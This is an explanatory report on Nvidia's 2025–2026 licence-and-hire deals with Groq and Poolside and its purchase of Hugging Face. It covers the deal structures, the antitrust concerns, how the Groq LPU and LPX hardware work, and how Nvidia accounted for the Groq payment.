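# Nvidia's deals with Groq, Poolside and Hugging Face, 2025–2026

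## What are the three deals, and what is a licence-and-hire deal?

Nvidia is an American company that designs the chips on which most artificial intelligence (AI) runs. Between December 2025 and September 2026 it made deals with three younger AI companies, at reported prices totalling nearly $39 billion. It licensed the technology of Groq, a chip designer, and hired Groq's leaders. It licensed software from Poolside, a developer of AI models, and offered jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff. Then it agreed to buy Hugging Face, whose website is one of the main places where people share AI models.

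Groq and Poolside remain separate companies. Hugging Face is to become part of Nvidia, which in early December 2026 was still aiming to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

### Nvidia's chips and the models that run on them

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that carries out many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw the images in video games, but neural networks need much the same arithmetic. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $216 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, including $194 billion from data centres. In a letter to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put the company's share of the market for high-end data-centre GPUs at roughly 90%.

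Developers use these chips to train models and to run them. Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, using an enormous amount of data. Running a finished model is called inference, and it happens every time somebody asks the model a question. Nvidia told its shareholders that inference has overtaken training as the larger workload. This matters for the Groq deal because Nvidia's position is less secure in inference. GPUs dominate training, but Warren and Blumenthal described the market for inference chips as more competitive, and Groq was one of the competitors. Groq's chip, the language processing unit (LPU), does only inference and keeps the model's weights in memory on the chip.

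The deals with Poolside and Hugging Face concern models rather than chips. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run on their own machines and adapt. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed, so customers can use them only through services that the developer controls or approves. Nvidia publishes a family of open-weight models called Nemotron. It has a commercial reason to want more open-weight models, whoever makes them, because an organisation that runs its own model needs chips. Nvidia wrote to shareholders that open models "activate demand across the entire stack." Most people who want an open-weight model look for it on Hugging Face's website, the Hub. More than 18 million people use the Hub to share over 3 million models, according to Huang's announcement of the purchase, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026).

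### The deals side by side

| | Groq | Poolside | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Announced 24 December 2025 | First reported 20 August 2026 | Signed 2 September 2026, announced the next day |
| Headline price | $20 billion | $6 billion, plus $1 billion for a stake | $12.93 billion |
| Legal form | Non-exclusive licence, with hiring | Non-exclusive licence, with hiring and a minority investment | Purchase of the whole company |
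| People | Founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and other staff | Job offers to 109 staff; the three founders stay | Staff move with the company |
| The company afterwards | Independent, under a new chief executive; still runs its cloud service | Independent; the founders have not announced its new direction | Due to become part of Nvidia in the first half of 2027; keeps its brand and stays open to rival hardware |

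The headline prices in the table are the figures reported in the news, and they come from very different sources. Alex Davis, whose firm Disruptive is a large investor in Groq, gave CNBC the $20 billion figure for Groq on the day of the announcement. Groq gave no price. Nvidia later recorded a lower price of $13.0 billion at closing and another $4.0 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). It booked most of that sum as goodwill, the part of a price that accountants cannot assign to identifiable assets such as technology or contracts.

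The Poolside terms come from a letter the company sent to its investors, which the newsletter Newcomer obtained. Nvidia had not commented publicly on them when TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* appeared in August. The Hugging Face price is the most certain of the three because Huang himself published the figure, $12,930,300,000. About $11.9 billion of that goes to Hugging Face's shareholders, and the rest, up to $1 billion, is equity that Nvidia will use to retain staff.

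### How a licence-and-hire deal works

In a licence-and-hire deal, a company licenses a startup's technology and hires much of its staff, while the startup remains a separate company. The press often calls this a "reverse acquihire". In its older sense, "acquihire" means buying a small company for its employees, but some reporters use the word for both kinds of deal.

A licence-and-hire deal begins with a licence. The startup keeps its patents, designs and code, and the buyer pays a fee to use them. The fee initially goes to the company rather than its shareholders. Nvidia's licences from Groq and Poolside are both non-exclusive, so each startup can license the same technology to anyone else, including Nvidia's competitors.

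A licence to use a chip design or software is worth much less without the engineers who understand it, so the buyer also offers them jobs. Groq announced that Ross, Madra and others would join Nvidia "to help advance and scale the licensed technology." These are individual employment contracts, and in principle anyone can turn one down. Who moves differs from deal to deal. Groq lost its founder and its president. Poolside's three founders are staying, but Nvidia has made offers to nearly everyone who built the product. Latent Space, an AI newsletter and podcast, estimated that the 109 people with offers make up the overwhelming majority of Poolside's technical employees. A few weeks earlier, Poolside's chief executive, Eiso Kant, had told the same outlet that the company had fewer than 115 engineers and researchers, including himself.

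The startup now has a large sum of money and far fewer people to spend it on. Its investors invested in the hope of a sale or a stock-market listing, and a payout from the licence fee gives them something close to the proceeds of a sale. They also keep their shares in what remains of the company. TNW reported that Poolside intends to distribute the whole $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027.

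The company left behind continues the business that the buyer did not take. Groq still runs GroqCloud, which lets customers use its chips over the internet, and its former finance chief, Simon Edwards, now leads the company. An infrastructure company that Poolside spun out in January 2026 is building a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Texas, but the founders told investors that they were "not ready to share the updated vision" for Poolside itself.

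Some buyers also take a stake in the remaining company. Nvidia is investing $1 billion in Poolside at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion (the agreed value of the company before the new cash), which buys about 8% of the company. In August 2026, Nvidia also took part in a funding round that valued the remaining Groq at $3.5 billion.

### What an ordinary purchase would have included

When one company buys another outright, it normally buys the shares and gets everything the company has. That includes the patents and customer contracts, but also the leases, the debts, employees the buyer would not have chosen, and any later lawsuits over past conduct. The shareholders receive the money and keep no stake in the business. The new owner then decides who else may use the technology.

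Under a licence, the buyer gives up that last power. Nothing in the published terms stops Groq from licensing its designs to another chipmaker, and Nvidia has no claim on GroqCloud's revenue beyond whatever its small shareholding brings. In exchange, Nvidia avoids taking on Groq's liabilities and unwanted parts of the business.

A licence-and-hire deal also gives the buyer what it wants sooner than an acquisition would. Nvidia had closed its first such deal, with the startup Enfabrica, before the public heard of it. The Hugging Face purchase depends on regulatory clearances, as The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026) noted, and the two companies have given themselves until the middle of 2027 to complete it. Much of that difference comes from premerger notification, the duty under the US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act to report large acquisitions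 to the authorities and wait before closing. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025) and many other reports describe avoiding antitrust scrutiny as an ordinary feature of reverse acquihires, but whether the law allows this is disputed.

Huang told Nvidia's employees in an email obtained by CNBC, "We are not acquiring Groq as a company," and a spokesperson repeated this to PYMNTS. Poolside's founders told their investors that their deal was neither an acquisition nor an acquihire. But Davis said that Nvidia was getting all of Groq's assets except the cloud business, and Warren and Blumenthal wrote that Nvidia had acquired Groq "in all but name." They argued that a non-exclusive licence loses its value to other companies once the engineers have left, because Groq's designs will stop improving while rival designs continue to improve.

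Nvidia is right on the legal point, because Groq still owns its technology and can sell licences to it. The senators' economic argument is also strong, though it probably goes a little too far. Investors valued Groq at about $6.9 billion in September 2025, before the deal, and at $3.5 billion eleven months later. Some of the $3.5 billion may be cash, but investors would not have valued an empty shell that highly.

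### Earlier cases at other companies

Other companies made licence-and-hire deals before Nvidia. In 2024, Inflection AI's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and much of its team moved to Microsoft under a deal that left the startup independent, according to AFP's report on Groq. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that year, and Google made one with the founders of Character.AI.

In June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a deal with Scale AI, whose founder, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta with several colleagues. In July Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion, including licensing fees, in a deal that brought over Varun Mohan, the chief executive of the coding startup Windsurf, and some of its research staff.

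The Scale AI deal fits the pattern less well than the deals it is usually listed with. Meta took a 49% stake, and the deal valued Scale at $29 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025). That makes the shares worth $14.2 billion, which is practically the entire price. Meta also hired Scale's founder. Google's money, by contrast, went on a licence and on people, as far as outsiders can tell.

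Latent Space classifies these deals differently, by who is recruited. It calls the Windsurf, Character.AI and Scale deals "execuhires" because the executives left and most of the employees stayed. Poolside was the first deal it knew of in which the founders stayed and the technical team received the offers. That difference matters a lot to employees, because the complaint about the earlier deals was that a few leaders did well while their colleagues kept their jobs at a company that had lost its purpose.

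### Enfabrica, Nvidia's first licence-and-hire deal

Nvidia made its first licence-and-hire deal in September 2025, three months before the Groq deal, with Enfabrica, a hardware startup founded in 2019 that worked on the connections between chips. A large AI model runs on thousands of GPUs that spend much of their time passing data to one another, so a slow connection leaves expensive processors idle. Enfabrica said its technology could link more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's newest products at the time were racks of 72 GPUs, and this kind of technology could help Nvidia make a cluster of racks behave like a single computer.

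Nvidia paid over $900 million in cash and stock to license Enfabrica's technology and hire its chief executive, Rochan Sankar, and other employees, according to CNBC's *Nvidia just spent over $900 million to hire Enfabrica CEO*. The article cites two unnamed people familiar with the arrangement. Nvidia declined to comment. The deal had closed a week before the story ran on 18 September, and Sankar had already joined Nvidia.

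The price was about one and a half times Enfabrica's valuation in late 2024, when it raised $115 million from a group that included Spark Capital, Arm, Samsung and Cisco. That round valued the company at about $600 million, including the new money. Nvidia was already an investor, having joined a $125 million round in 2023. It had likewise committed up to $1 billion to Poolside in October 2025, ten months before it took the licence.

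Nvidia's licence-and-hire deals with Enfabrica, Groq and Poolside total roughly $27 billion at headline prices, by TNW's count. That is about twice what Nvidia has agreed to pay for the whole of Hugging Face.

### Where the deals rank in Nvidia's history

Before Groq, Nvidia had seldom made large acquisitions. In September 2025 CNBC found only one deal above a billion dollars that the company had ever made, the $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking chips, announced in 2019. Much of Nvidia's current product line depends on Mellanox's networking technology. Nvidia later tried to buy the chip-design company Arm, but the deal collapsed in 2022 under pressure from regulators. Its other takeovers were far smaller, such as the $700 million purchase of the Israeli software company Run:ai. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software*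 also mentions the $400 million purchase of Kumo AI in June 2026.

Hugging Face is therefore Nvidia's second-largest deal by headline price, behind Groq. Estrada (2026) also ranked it second in *Nvidia's $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang's vision*, published the day after the announcement. Groq ranks first even at the $17 billion recorded in Nvidia's accounts, which is well above Hugging Face's $12.93 billion. Mellanox and Poolside come next, and their order depends on whether Nvidia's $1 billion investment in Poolside is counted. Poolside's licence fee alone is smaller than the price of Mellanox, but the fee and the investment together are slightly larger.

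Hugging Face would be Nvidia's largest purchase of a whole company, at almost twice the price of Mellanox. Mellanox remains its largest completed takeover until the Hugging Face deal closes. Nvidia bought no company of comparable size between the two, and NVIDIA (2026) reported spending $298 million on acquisitions in the six months to 26 July 2026.

These rankings leave out minority investments, in which Nvidia buys some of a company's shares without taking it over or licensing anything. In the same six months, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies, more than any of the deals above cost.

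## What technology did Nvidia get from Groq?

Nvidia got the design of a new Groq chip, the software that controls it and most of the engineers who had made both. Groq's chips answer a single user much faster than GPUs can, though at a higher cost per word. Less than three months after the deal, Nvidia announced the Groq 3 LPX, a product built on this technology, which went into full production in August 2026.

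### Why memory speed limits text generation

Chips handle each request to a language model in two phases. During prefill, they process the whole prompt at once, doing a lot of arithmetic in parallel. During decode, they generate the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They must finish each token before starting the next, because each new token depends on the previous one.

For every token of the answer, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory and multiply them by the numbers that represent the text. With only one user to serve, the fetching takes far longer than the multiplying. NVIDIA describes decode as "fundamentally memory subsystem bound" in a technical post about Rubin, its newest GPU. For a single user, this puts a simple upper limit on speed:

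tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. For each token, the chip mostly reads the weights that the model uses for that token. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so the chip reads only the weights in use.

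Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, is dense, so a chip must read all 31 billion parameters for each token. At one byte per parameter, that is 31 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia lists the Rubin GPU's memory bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes (TB) per second, which limits it to about 620 tokens per second (19,200 ÷ 31). Nvidia's technical post gives a higher peak of 22 TB per second, which would raise the limit to about 710. Groq's newest LPU reads 150 TB per second from its own memory, for a limit of about 4,800.

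That comparison slightly favors the LPU, because Rubin can also store weights in a 4-bit format, which halves the data it has to read and doubles its limit to about 1,240 tokens per second. The current LPU has no 4-bit format, according to ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA*.

The chip must also read the KV cache, a stored record of the conversation so far, which grows with every token, so long conversations run more slowly. Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small model guess the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. One reading of the large model's weights can therefore yield several tokens. *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the usual gain at 1.5 to 2 tokens per pass.

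The formula gives the speed for one user but is little help in estimating cost. Once a GPU has fetched a weight, it can apply it to many users' requests before fetching the next one. If a hundred people use Gemma at the same time, each could in principle still get up to 620 tokens per second, and the GPU would produce up to 62,000 per second in total without reading the weights any more often. Engineers call this batching, and it makes GPUs cheap per token even though no single user gets an especially fast answer.

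### How the LPU works

A GPU keeps a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. The LPU's on-chip memory is static random-access memory (SRAM), which is much faster but takes up so much silicon that only a small amount fits. The third-generation chip, which Nvidia calls the Groq 3 LPU, has 500 megabytes of SRAM, less than a five-hundredth of the memory of a Rubin GPU.

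| | Rubin GPU | Groq 3 LPU |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 288 GB of HBM | 0.5 GB of SRAM |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 TB per second | 150 TB per second |
| 8-bit operations per second | 17.5 quadrillion | 1.2 quadrillion |
| Single-user limit for a 31-billion-parameter model at one byte per weight | about 620 tokens per second | about 4,800 tokens per second |
| Chips in a rack | 72 | 256 |
| Memory in a rack | 20,700 GB | 128 GB |
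| Memory bandwidth of a rack | 1,400 TB per second | 40,000 TB per second |

The limit of 4,800 tokens per second assumes that the chips work strictly one after another. Gemma does not fit on one LPU and takes 62 of them. Each chip takes about 3.3 microseconds to read its half-gigabyte of the model, so all 62 take about 207 microseconds per token, or 4,800 tokens per second. Chips that share the work on each layer can read at the same time and exceed that limit, but they must constantly exchange partial results.

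An ordinary processor makes many decisions while a program is running, such as which instruction to execute next and which data to keep in nearby memory, and this makes its timing hard to predict. Groq moved these decisions into the compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip. *Inside NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*, NVIDIA's technical post on the new product, explains that the compiler schedules every calculation and data movement in advance. The hardware also corrects for slight drift between the clocks of different chips, so that hundreds of LPUs can follow one schedule.

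Patel and colleagues explain that Groq made this predictability possible by using a single level of SRAM instead of the usual hierarchy of caches. The chip consists of strips that each do one kind of job, such as multiplying matrices, storing data or rearranging it. Data flows across the strips in 320-byte packets.

The compiler's timetable saves the most time when chips communicate. On many systems, one chip asks for data, another confirms that it has the data, and the transfer may then have to wait for a free connection. With large batches these delays hardly matter, because sending the data takes much longer. Generating a token for a single user involves many tiny transfers, and Nvidia notes in a later post that coordinating them can take more time than splitting the work across chips saves. An LPU sends each packet on the clock cycle the compiler has chosen, and the receiving chip is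 scheduled to use it on arrival. The sending LPU can transmit the first 320 bytes of a result while it is still calculating the rest.

### How many chips a model needs

An LPU holds 500 million parameters at one byte each, so a model needs two chips per billion parameters. The table below counts only the weights and rounds up to whole chips and racks. The parameter count for DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model, comes from The Cryptonomist (2026).

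| Model | Size of the weights | Rubin GPUs | Groq 3 LPUs | Racks of LPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 31 GB | 1 | 62 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1, 685 billion | 685 GB | 3 | 1,370 | 6 |
| A model with 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 4 | 2,000 | 8 |
| A model with 2 trillion | 2,000 GB | 7 | 4,000 | 16 |

Mixture-of-experts models use LPUs inefficiently. They need only a small part of their weights for each token, so those weights can be read quickly, but the system must still store every expert because the next token may need a different one. A model with a trillion parameters therefore takes up 2,000 LPUs, even if most of them are idle at any given moment.

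The memory shortage was worse on Groq's first chip, which had only 230 megabytes of SRAM, so Gemma would have needed 135 of the chips. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* calls the shortage that design's only downside, which seems to understate its effect on cost. The weights use up most of the SRAM and leave little room for the KV caches of many simultaneous users, so an LPU system cannot spread its cost over large batches as a GPU can. Patel and colleagues conclude that LPUs alone are not economical for serving tokens at scale, but they think the chips are still worth having because some customers will pay much more for speed.

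### The chip designs and the engineers

Groq had been struggling to turn its design into products. Its first chip, from 2020, used a 14-nanometre manufacturing process that was already old. The second never reached customers because the connections between chips could not run at the planned speed. Nvidia's first LPU is Groq's third-generation chip under a new name. Patel and colleagues report that it appears to fix the connection fault and that Nvidia had no part in designing it.

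Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, had previously worked on Google's AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and most of Groq's team went with him to Nvidia. The engineers matter more here than in a typical chip deal because so much of the LPU's performance comes from the compiler. More Than Moore compares the chip to a signal processor that needs close attention from its programmers. Nvidia's customers write their software for CUDA, the company's programming platform, but the LPU did not support CUDA natively at the launch in March, according to daily.dev's summary of an article in The Register. Nvidia would therefore have had few ways to program the chip without the people who wrote Groq's software.

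Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data-centre computing business, said that work on the new product began only after the deal, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026). Nvidia announced the product 82 days after it announced the licence. It could move that quickly because the chip was ready and Nvidia already had a modular rack for it.

Nvidia also took over Groq's plans for later chips. It expects to release the LP35 in 2027, with support for Nvidia's 4-bit format. In that format, the trillion-parameter model in the table would need about 1,000 LPUs instead of 2,000. The LP40, expected in 2028, would use Nvidia's own connections between chips. According to Patel and colleagues, the plans for the LP40 also include a layer of memory bonded directly onto the processor, denser than SRAM but slightly slower. That would address the design's main weakness, the small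 amount of memory on each chip.

Nvidia can also add LPUs to its output without making fewer GPUs. Samsung makes the current LPU, which uses no HBM, while Nvidia's GPUs depend on HBM and on capacity at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, both of which are scarce. A different GPU design would have competed with Rubin for the same supplies. This advantage will shrink with the LP40, which TSMC is due to make.

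### The Groq 3 LPX and its division of work with GPUs

Nvidia announced the Groq 3 LPX, a liquid-cooled rack of 256 LPUs, on 16 March 2026 at GTC, its annual conference. Nvidia sells it as an optional companion to the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. The version shown in March had 32 trays of eight chips. Patel and colleagues predicted that the production version would have 16 trays of 16, and a later post by NVIDIA (2026) describes that arrangement.

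Nvidia designed the two racks to share the work on a single answer. The GPUs handle prefill, which suits their arithmetic power and large memory. For decode, Nvidia's main proposal is to split each layer of the model between the two racks. The attention part, which uses all the earlier tokens, stays on the GPUs because it needs the large and growing KV cache. The feed-forward part, which then processes the current token separately, needs only fixed weights, so it suits the LPU's precomputed timetable.

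The steps for each new token are as follows:

1. The GPUs compute attention for the first layer, using the KV cache in their memory.
2. They send the result, a small set of numbers, over an Ethernet network to the LPUs.
3. The LPUs run the layer's feed-forward part, or the few experts that the model has selected, and send the output back.
4. The GPUs start on the next layer, and the cycle repeats until the last one.

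For a model with 40 layers, this means 40 round trips per token, according to The Cryptonomist. At 400 tokens per second, the two racks would have to complete 16,000 round trips every second, which leaves about 62 microseconds for each, including the calculations, so the network can easily become the bottleneck. Patel and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to split the users into small groups and alternate between them, so that the GPUs work on one group while the LPUs work on another.

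The division saves the memory that the LPUs would otherwise need for conversations. When the GPUs keep all the KV caches, the system can serve more users at once, and each expert on the LPUs receives more tokens to process. The division does not save many LPUs, because about 98% of DeepSeek R1's parameters belong to the feed-forward part. The LPUs would still have to hold 669 GB of weights, which takes six racks.

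Nvidia suggests two other arrangements. In the first, the LPUs handle all of decode after the GPUs finish prefill. This avoids the constant round trips, but the LPUs must then store the KV cache as well. In the second, the LPUs run only the small guessing model for speculative decoding, and the GPUs run the large model that checks the guesses. The second arrangement needs far fewer LPUs because they never hold the large model.

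Nvidia's best-known claim is that the combination delivers up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 NVL72, its previous generation of GPU racks. That figure is a projection for a model with 2 trillion parameters at 400 tokens per second per user, a speed at which the older GPUs perform very badly. It also includes the improvement from the older GPUs to Rubin, so it is a poor measure of what the LPUs add. Nvidia's revenue estimates separate the two better. It projects up to five times the revenue per megawatt of the older racks from Vera Rubin alone and up to ten times with the LPX added, which means the LPUs at best double revenue per megawatt.

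Even that doubling depends on customers who will pay for speed. In its projections, Nvidia assumes a price of $45 per million tokens for the premium service, compared with $6 for the tier just below it. It advises keeping bulk work, such as processing documents overnight, on GPUs.

### Speed tests and first customers

Nvidia announced full production on 24 August 2026, together with the first outside measurement of the system's speed. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and the services that run them, tested Gemma 4 31B on an LPX system in one of Nvidia's own data centres. The system generated a median of 3,431 tokens per second with an input of 100,000 tokens and 3,382 with an input of 10,000, so the longer input did not slow it down.

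At that speed, a programming assistant can write 5,000 tokens in about a second and a half. Today's most popular tools, which Nvidia says run at around 60 tokens per second, would take well over a minute. In its own test on coding questions, Nvidia measured a median of 4,767 tokens per second, and a fifth of the tasks ran faster than 5,500. The chips could reach only 4,800 working one at a time, so they must have been sharing the work on each layer or using some form of speculative decoding.

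The measurements also show how much the timetable matters. A full rack of LPUs could read Gemma's weights in less than a microsecond but took about 290 microseconds to produce each token, so memory bandwidth was no longer the limit. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs could read the same weights in about 22 microseconds, which would allow 45,000 tokens per second if bandwidth were the only limit. GPUs cannot come close to that speed for a single user because their many small exchanges take too long. The scheduling was therefore probably at least as valuable to Nvidia as Groq's fast memory, which any chipmaker with enough silicon could copy.

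However, Gemma is a small model that fits in a single rack with about 97 GB of SRAM to spare. Artificial Analysis did not test a model with a trillion parameters, which would have to run across many racks or share its layers with GPUs. Nvidia's figures for such models are still projections. The test also measured speed but not cost, so it does not show whether the system can earn back its price. Jon Peddie Research expects the larger test to be the economics of real deployments and how well the LPX works with Vera Rubin in production. Nvidia also claimed that the LPX responds four times faster than "the nearest alternative platform", but its announcement did not identify that platform (NVIDIA, 2026).

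Nebius is the first cloud company to adopt the LPX and plans to offer it through Token Factory, its service for running models. Nvidia said Groq would be among the next to adopt it. Groq invented the LPU, and Nvidia uses the names "Groq" and "LPU" under licence from Groq. Groq now plans to use racks that Nvidia builds around the LPU. *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026) also mentions this plan. The engineers in that lawsuit say the deal gave Nvidia both the chip and the team behind it.

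In December 2026 Nvidia reported a use for LPUs outside language models. Quantum computers make frequent errors, and a conventional computer has about 10 microseconds to work out what went wrong so that the calculation can continue. Nvidia's researchers ran this task on LPUs. For one common type of error-correcting code, the LPUs were more than ten times as fast as a standard program on a CPU. For another type, they responded more than a hundred times faster than a GPU. The market is tiny so far, but the task suits Groq's design because engineers know the processor's response time in advance.

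### Did Nvidia need the technology, or did it want to remove a rival?

Buck said that Nvidia turned to Groq because GPUs serve AI systems in high volume while LPUs generate tokens with very little delay. The limits worked out above support his explanation. The case for LPUs is much weaker for inference as a whole, because batching still makes GPUs cheaper for serving most users.

OpenAI, a major Nvidia customer, had been looking for alternatives to some of Nvidia's chips since 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI is unsatisfied with some Nvidia chips and looking for alternatives* (2026). Seven people told Reuters that OpenAI was unhappy with the speed of Nvidia's hardware for certain tasks, including software development. Some staff blamed GPUs for weaknesses in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The company wanted faster hardware for about 10% of its inference needs in the long run.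 In response to the story, OpenAI said that Nvidia powers the vast majority of its inference and offers the best performance for the money. Both accounts could be true, since Nvidia's chips could be the best value overall but too slow for some tasks.

In September 2025, Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a GPU specialized for prefill, and planned to leave decode to the ordinary Rubin. By March 2026, it had put the CPX on hold to concentrate on the LPX. Nvidia set aside its own chip for Groq's and planned two successors, so it probably wanted more than to remove Groq as a competitor.

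The Reuters report also contains evidence for the other motive. OpenAI had discussed getting faster chips from Groq and from Cerebras, another startup whose chips rely on large amounts of SRAM. As OpenAI's doubts about GPUs became clear, Nvidia approached both startups about a possible acquisition. Cerebras declined, and in January 2026 it announced a deal with OpenAI. Before signing with Nvidia, Groq had also attracted investors willing to value it at roughly $14 billion, about twice its September valuation. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, wrote that Groq's licensing deal with Nvidia "shut down OpenAI's talks". Groq declined to comment.

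The non-exclusive licence did not prevent Groq from supplying OpenAI, but a company that has lost its chip designers cannot promise a large customer several generations of hardware. This is the senators' complaint about how the licence works in practice.

Groq was not a strong competitor at the end of 2025. Its only chip on the market was five years old, and the next one had failed. Its third chip was a greater threat to Nvidia because it worked and the best-known AI company was interested in buying it. Patel and colleagues doubt that regulators would have approved a formal purchase of Groq, given Nvidia's market share.

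The evidence better supports the technical motive, because Nvidia has built and sold what it licensed. But whatever Nvidia intended, the deal also removed an independent supplier. Nvidia still has competitors in fast inference. Cerebras supplies OpenAI, Amazon is combining its own chips with Cerebras's, and Google has its TPUs. But unless another chipmaker takes a licence, anyone who wants Groq's newest chip will have to buy it from Nvidia or rent it from one of Nvidia's customers.

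## What did the Groq deal cost, and who was paid?

According to Nvidia's accounts, the Groq deal cost about $17 billion in cash, $3 billion less than headlines reported. The difference is probably stock that Nvidia promised to the engineers it hired. Most of the cash was meant for Groq's shareholders and employees. In 2026, Groq sought more money from investors to rebuild itself as a cloud company.

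### The headline price and the accounts

Groq investor Alex Davis gave CNBC the $20 billion figure, which SiliconANGLE and other outlets repeated. Warren and Blumenthal also relied on CNBC's article when they wrote to Nvidia in March 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) provided some separate support four days after the announcement, citing unnamed sources close to the deal and calling a value of around $20 billion accurate.

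Nvidia gave its own figures after its financial year ended in January. Its *Annual Review* (2026) lists $13.0 billion paid at closing and $4 billion payable within a year. The $4 billion includes imputed interest, the small part of a delayed payment that accountants treat as interest even if the contract does not mention any. The debt was therefore recorded at slightly less, $3.921 billion, on 25 January 2026.

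Nvidia does not explain the missing $3 billion in that note or in its note on stock-based pay. The most likely explanation is the stock it promised to Groq employees. According to Axios, Groq staff who moved to Nvidia held some shares they had not yet earned, and Nvidia agreed to replace these with its own stock at the $20 billion valuation. The staff earn that stock by staying at Nvidia. US accounting rules generally treat stock that depends on future work as pay, so it would count towards Davis's figure but not towards the purchase price in the accounts.

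For this to explain the whole gap, unearned staff shares would have to make up about 15% of Groq, which is high for a startup but possible. Nvidia's stock awards were large enough to include $3 billion for Groq's engineers. It granted stock worth $9.4 billion in the year to January 2026, and the figures in Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the next six months imply another $9.0 billion. But Nvidia does not say how much of this stock went to people from Groq.

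The $20 billion may also have been a valuation of all of Groq, including the cash it already had and the cloud business it kept. Either way, $17 billion is the better figure for what Nvidia paid Groq, and $20 billion may be closer to the full cost of the technology and the team.

### Why the accounts treat the deal as the purchase of a business

Nvidia recorded $14.4 billion of the price as goodwill and $2.5 billion as developed technology. Together these equal the $13.0 billion it had paid plus the $3.9 billion it owed.

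Nvidia valued the technology by estimating what it would cost to recreate. It gave the technology a useful life of five years, so it will deduct about $500 million a year from its profits. Nvidia makes no such yearly deduction for goodwill. It tests goodwill at least once a year and reduces the recorded value only if it concludes that the business is worth less than before. The Groq deal accounts for more than two thirds of the $20.8 billion of goodwill that Nvidia had in January 2026.

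A company that buys only a licence records the licence as an asset, and no goodwill arises. Goodwill appears only when the buyer acquires what accountants call a business. Under US rules this depends on what the buyer gets, and it need not buy any shares. There are two steps:

1. The buyer checks whether substantially all the value lies in a single identifiable asset or a group of similar ones. If it does, the deal is a purchase of assets. Groq's technology made up only about 15% of the recorded value, far too little to meet this test.
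2. The buyer then checks whether it has acquired both something to work with and a process for turning that into products. If there are no products or customers yet, an organised workforce with the right skills can count as the process.

Nvidia's deal fits the second step well because the chip designs were the input and the engineers were the workforce. Nvidia says it bought no customer contracts, existing products or shares, so the classification depended on the hiring. If Nvidia had licensed the same designs and left the engineers at Groq, it would almost certainly have recorded an ordinary asset. Even so, its cash-flow statement lists the $13.0 billion on its own line, separate from the $1.5 billion listed as acquisitions. Whether this matters to competition authorities is a separate legal question.

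Goodwill makes up about 85% of the recorded price, and Nvidia attributes it mainly to the workforce and the future development of the licensed technology. This supports the senators' view that the licence and the hiring belong together, since Nvidia values the designs at far less than it paid in total.

Groq's technology may have been worth more than 15% of the price, even though the other 85% counts as goodwill. A chip design can bring in far more profit than it would cost to recreate, and Nvidia saved years by getting one that was ready to manufacture. Much of the value of later LPUs also counts as goodwill, because the engineers still had to develop them.

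If Nvidia overpaid, or paid extra to keep Groq away from OpenAI, the goodwill also includes that money, and nobody can work out the amount from the published figures.

The split slightly raises Nvidia's reported profits. If Nvidia had assigned the whole $16.9 billion to technology with a five-year life, the yearly charge would have been about $3.4 billion instead of $500 million. Nvidia earned $120 billion in the year to January 2026, so the difference is only about 2% of its profit and can hardly have shaped the deal.

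The tax treatment is worth more. Nvidia can deduct the goodwill from its taxable income, and US law normally spreads that deduction over 15 years. At the federal rate of 21%, the deduction would save Nvidia about $3.0 billion in total. A company that buys another company's shares usually gets no such deduction, so the licence may have saved Nvidia money as well as time.

### The later payments

Nvidia's remaining debt to Groq grew slightly before it shrank. OpenCapital's *Accrued purchase consideration*, which tracks this item in Nvidia's accounts, shows $3.96 billion at the end of the quarter to April 2026, up 0.9% from January. The increase matches imputed interest of about 4% a year, which suggests that Nvidia had not yet paid any of the deferred amount.

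Nvidia reported paying Groq $2,944 million in the six months to 26 July, leaving $986 million still owed. The payment must have been made between late April and late July. Nvidia recorded it as a financing payment, like a loan repayment, because Groq had in effect given Nvidia credit.

These figures do not quite add up because of interest, since $3,921 million minus $2,944 million is $977 million. Nvidia probably paid a round $3.0 billion, counting $2,944 million as repayment and the rest as interest, and it will owe a round $1.0 billion when the last instalment falls due.

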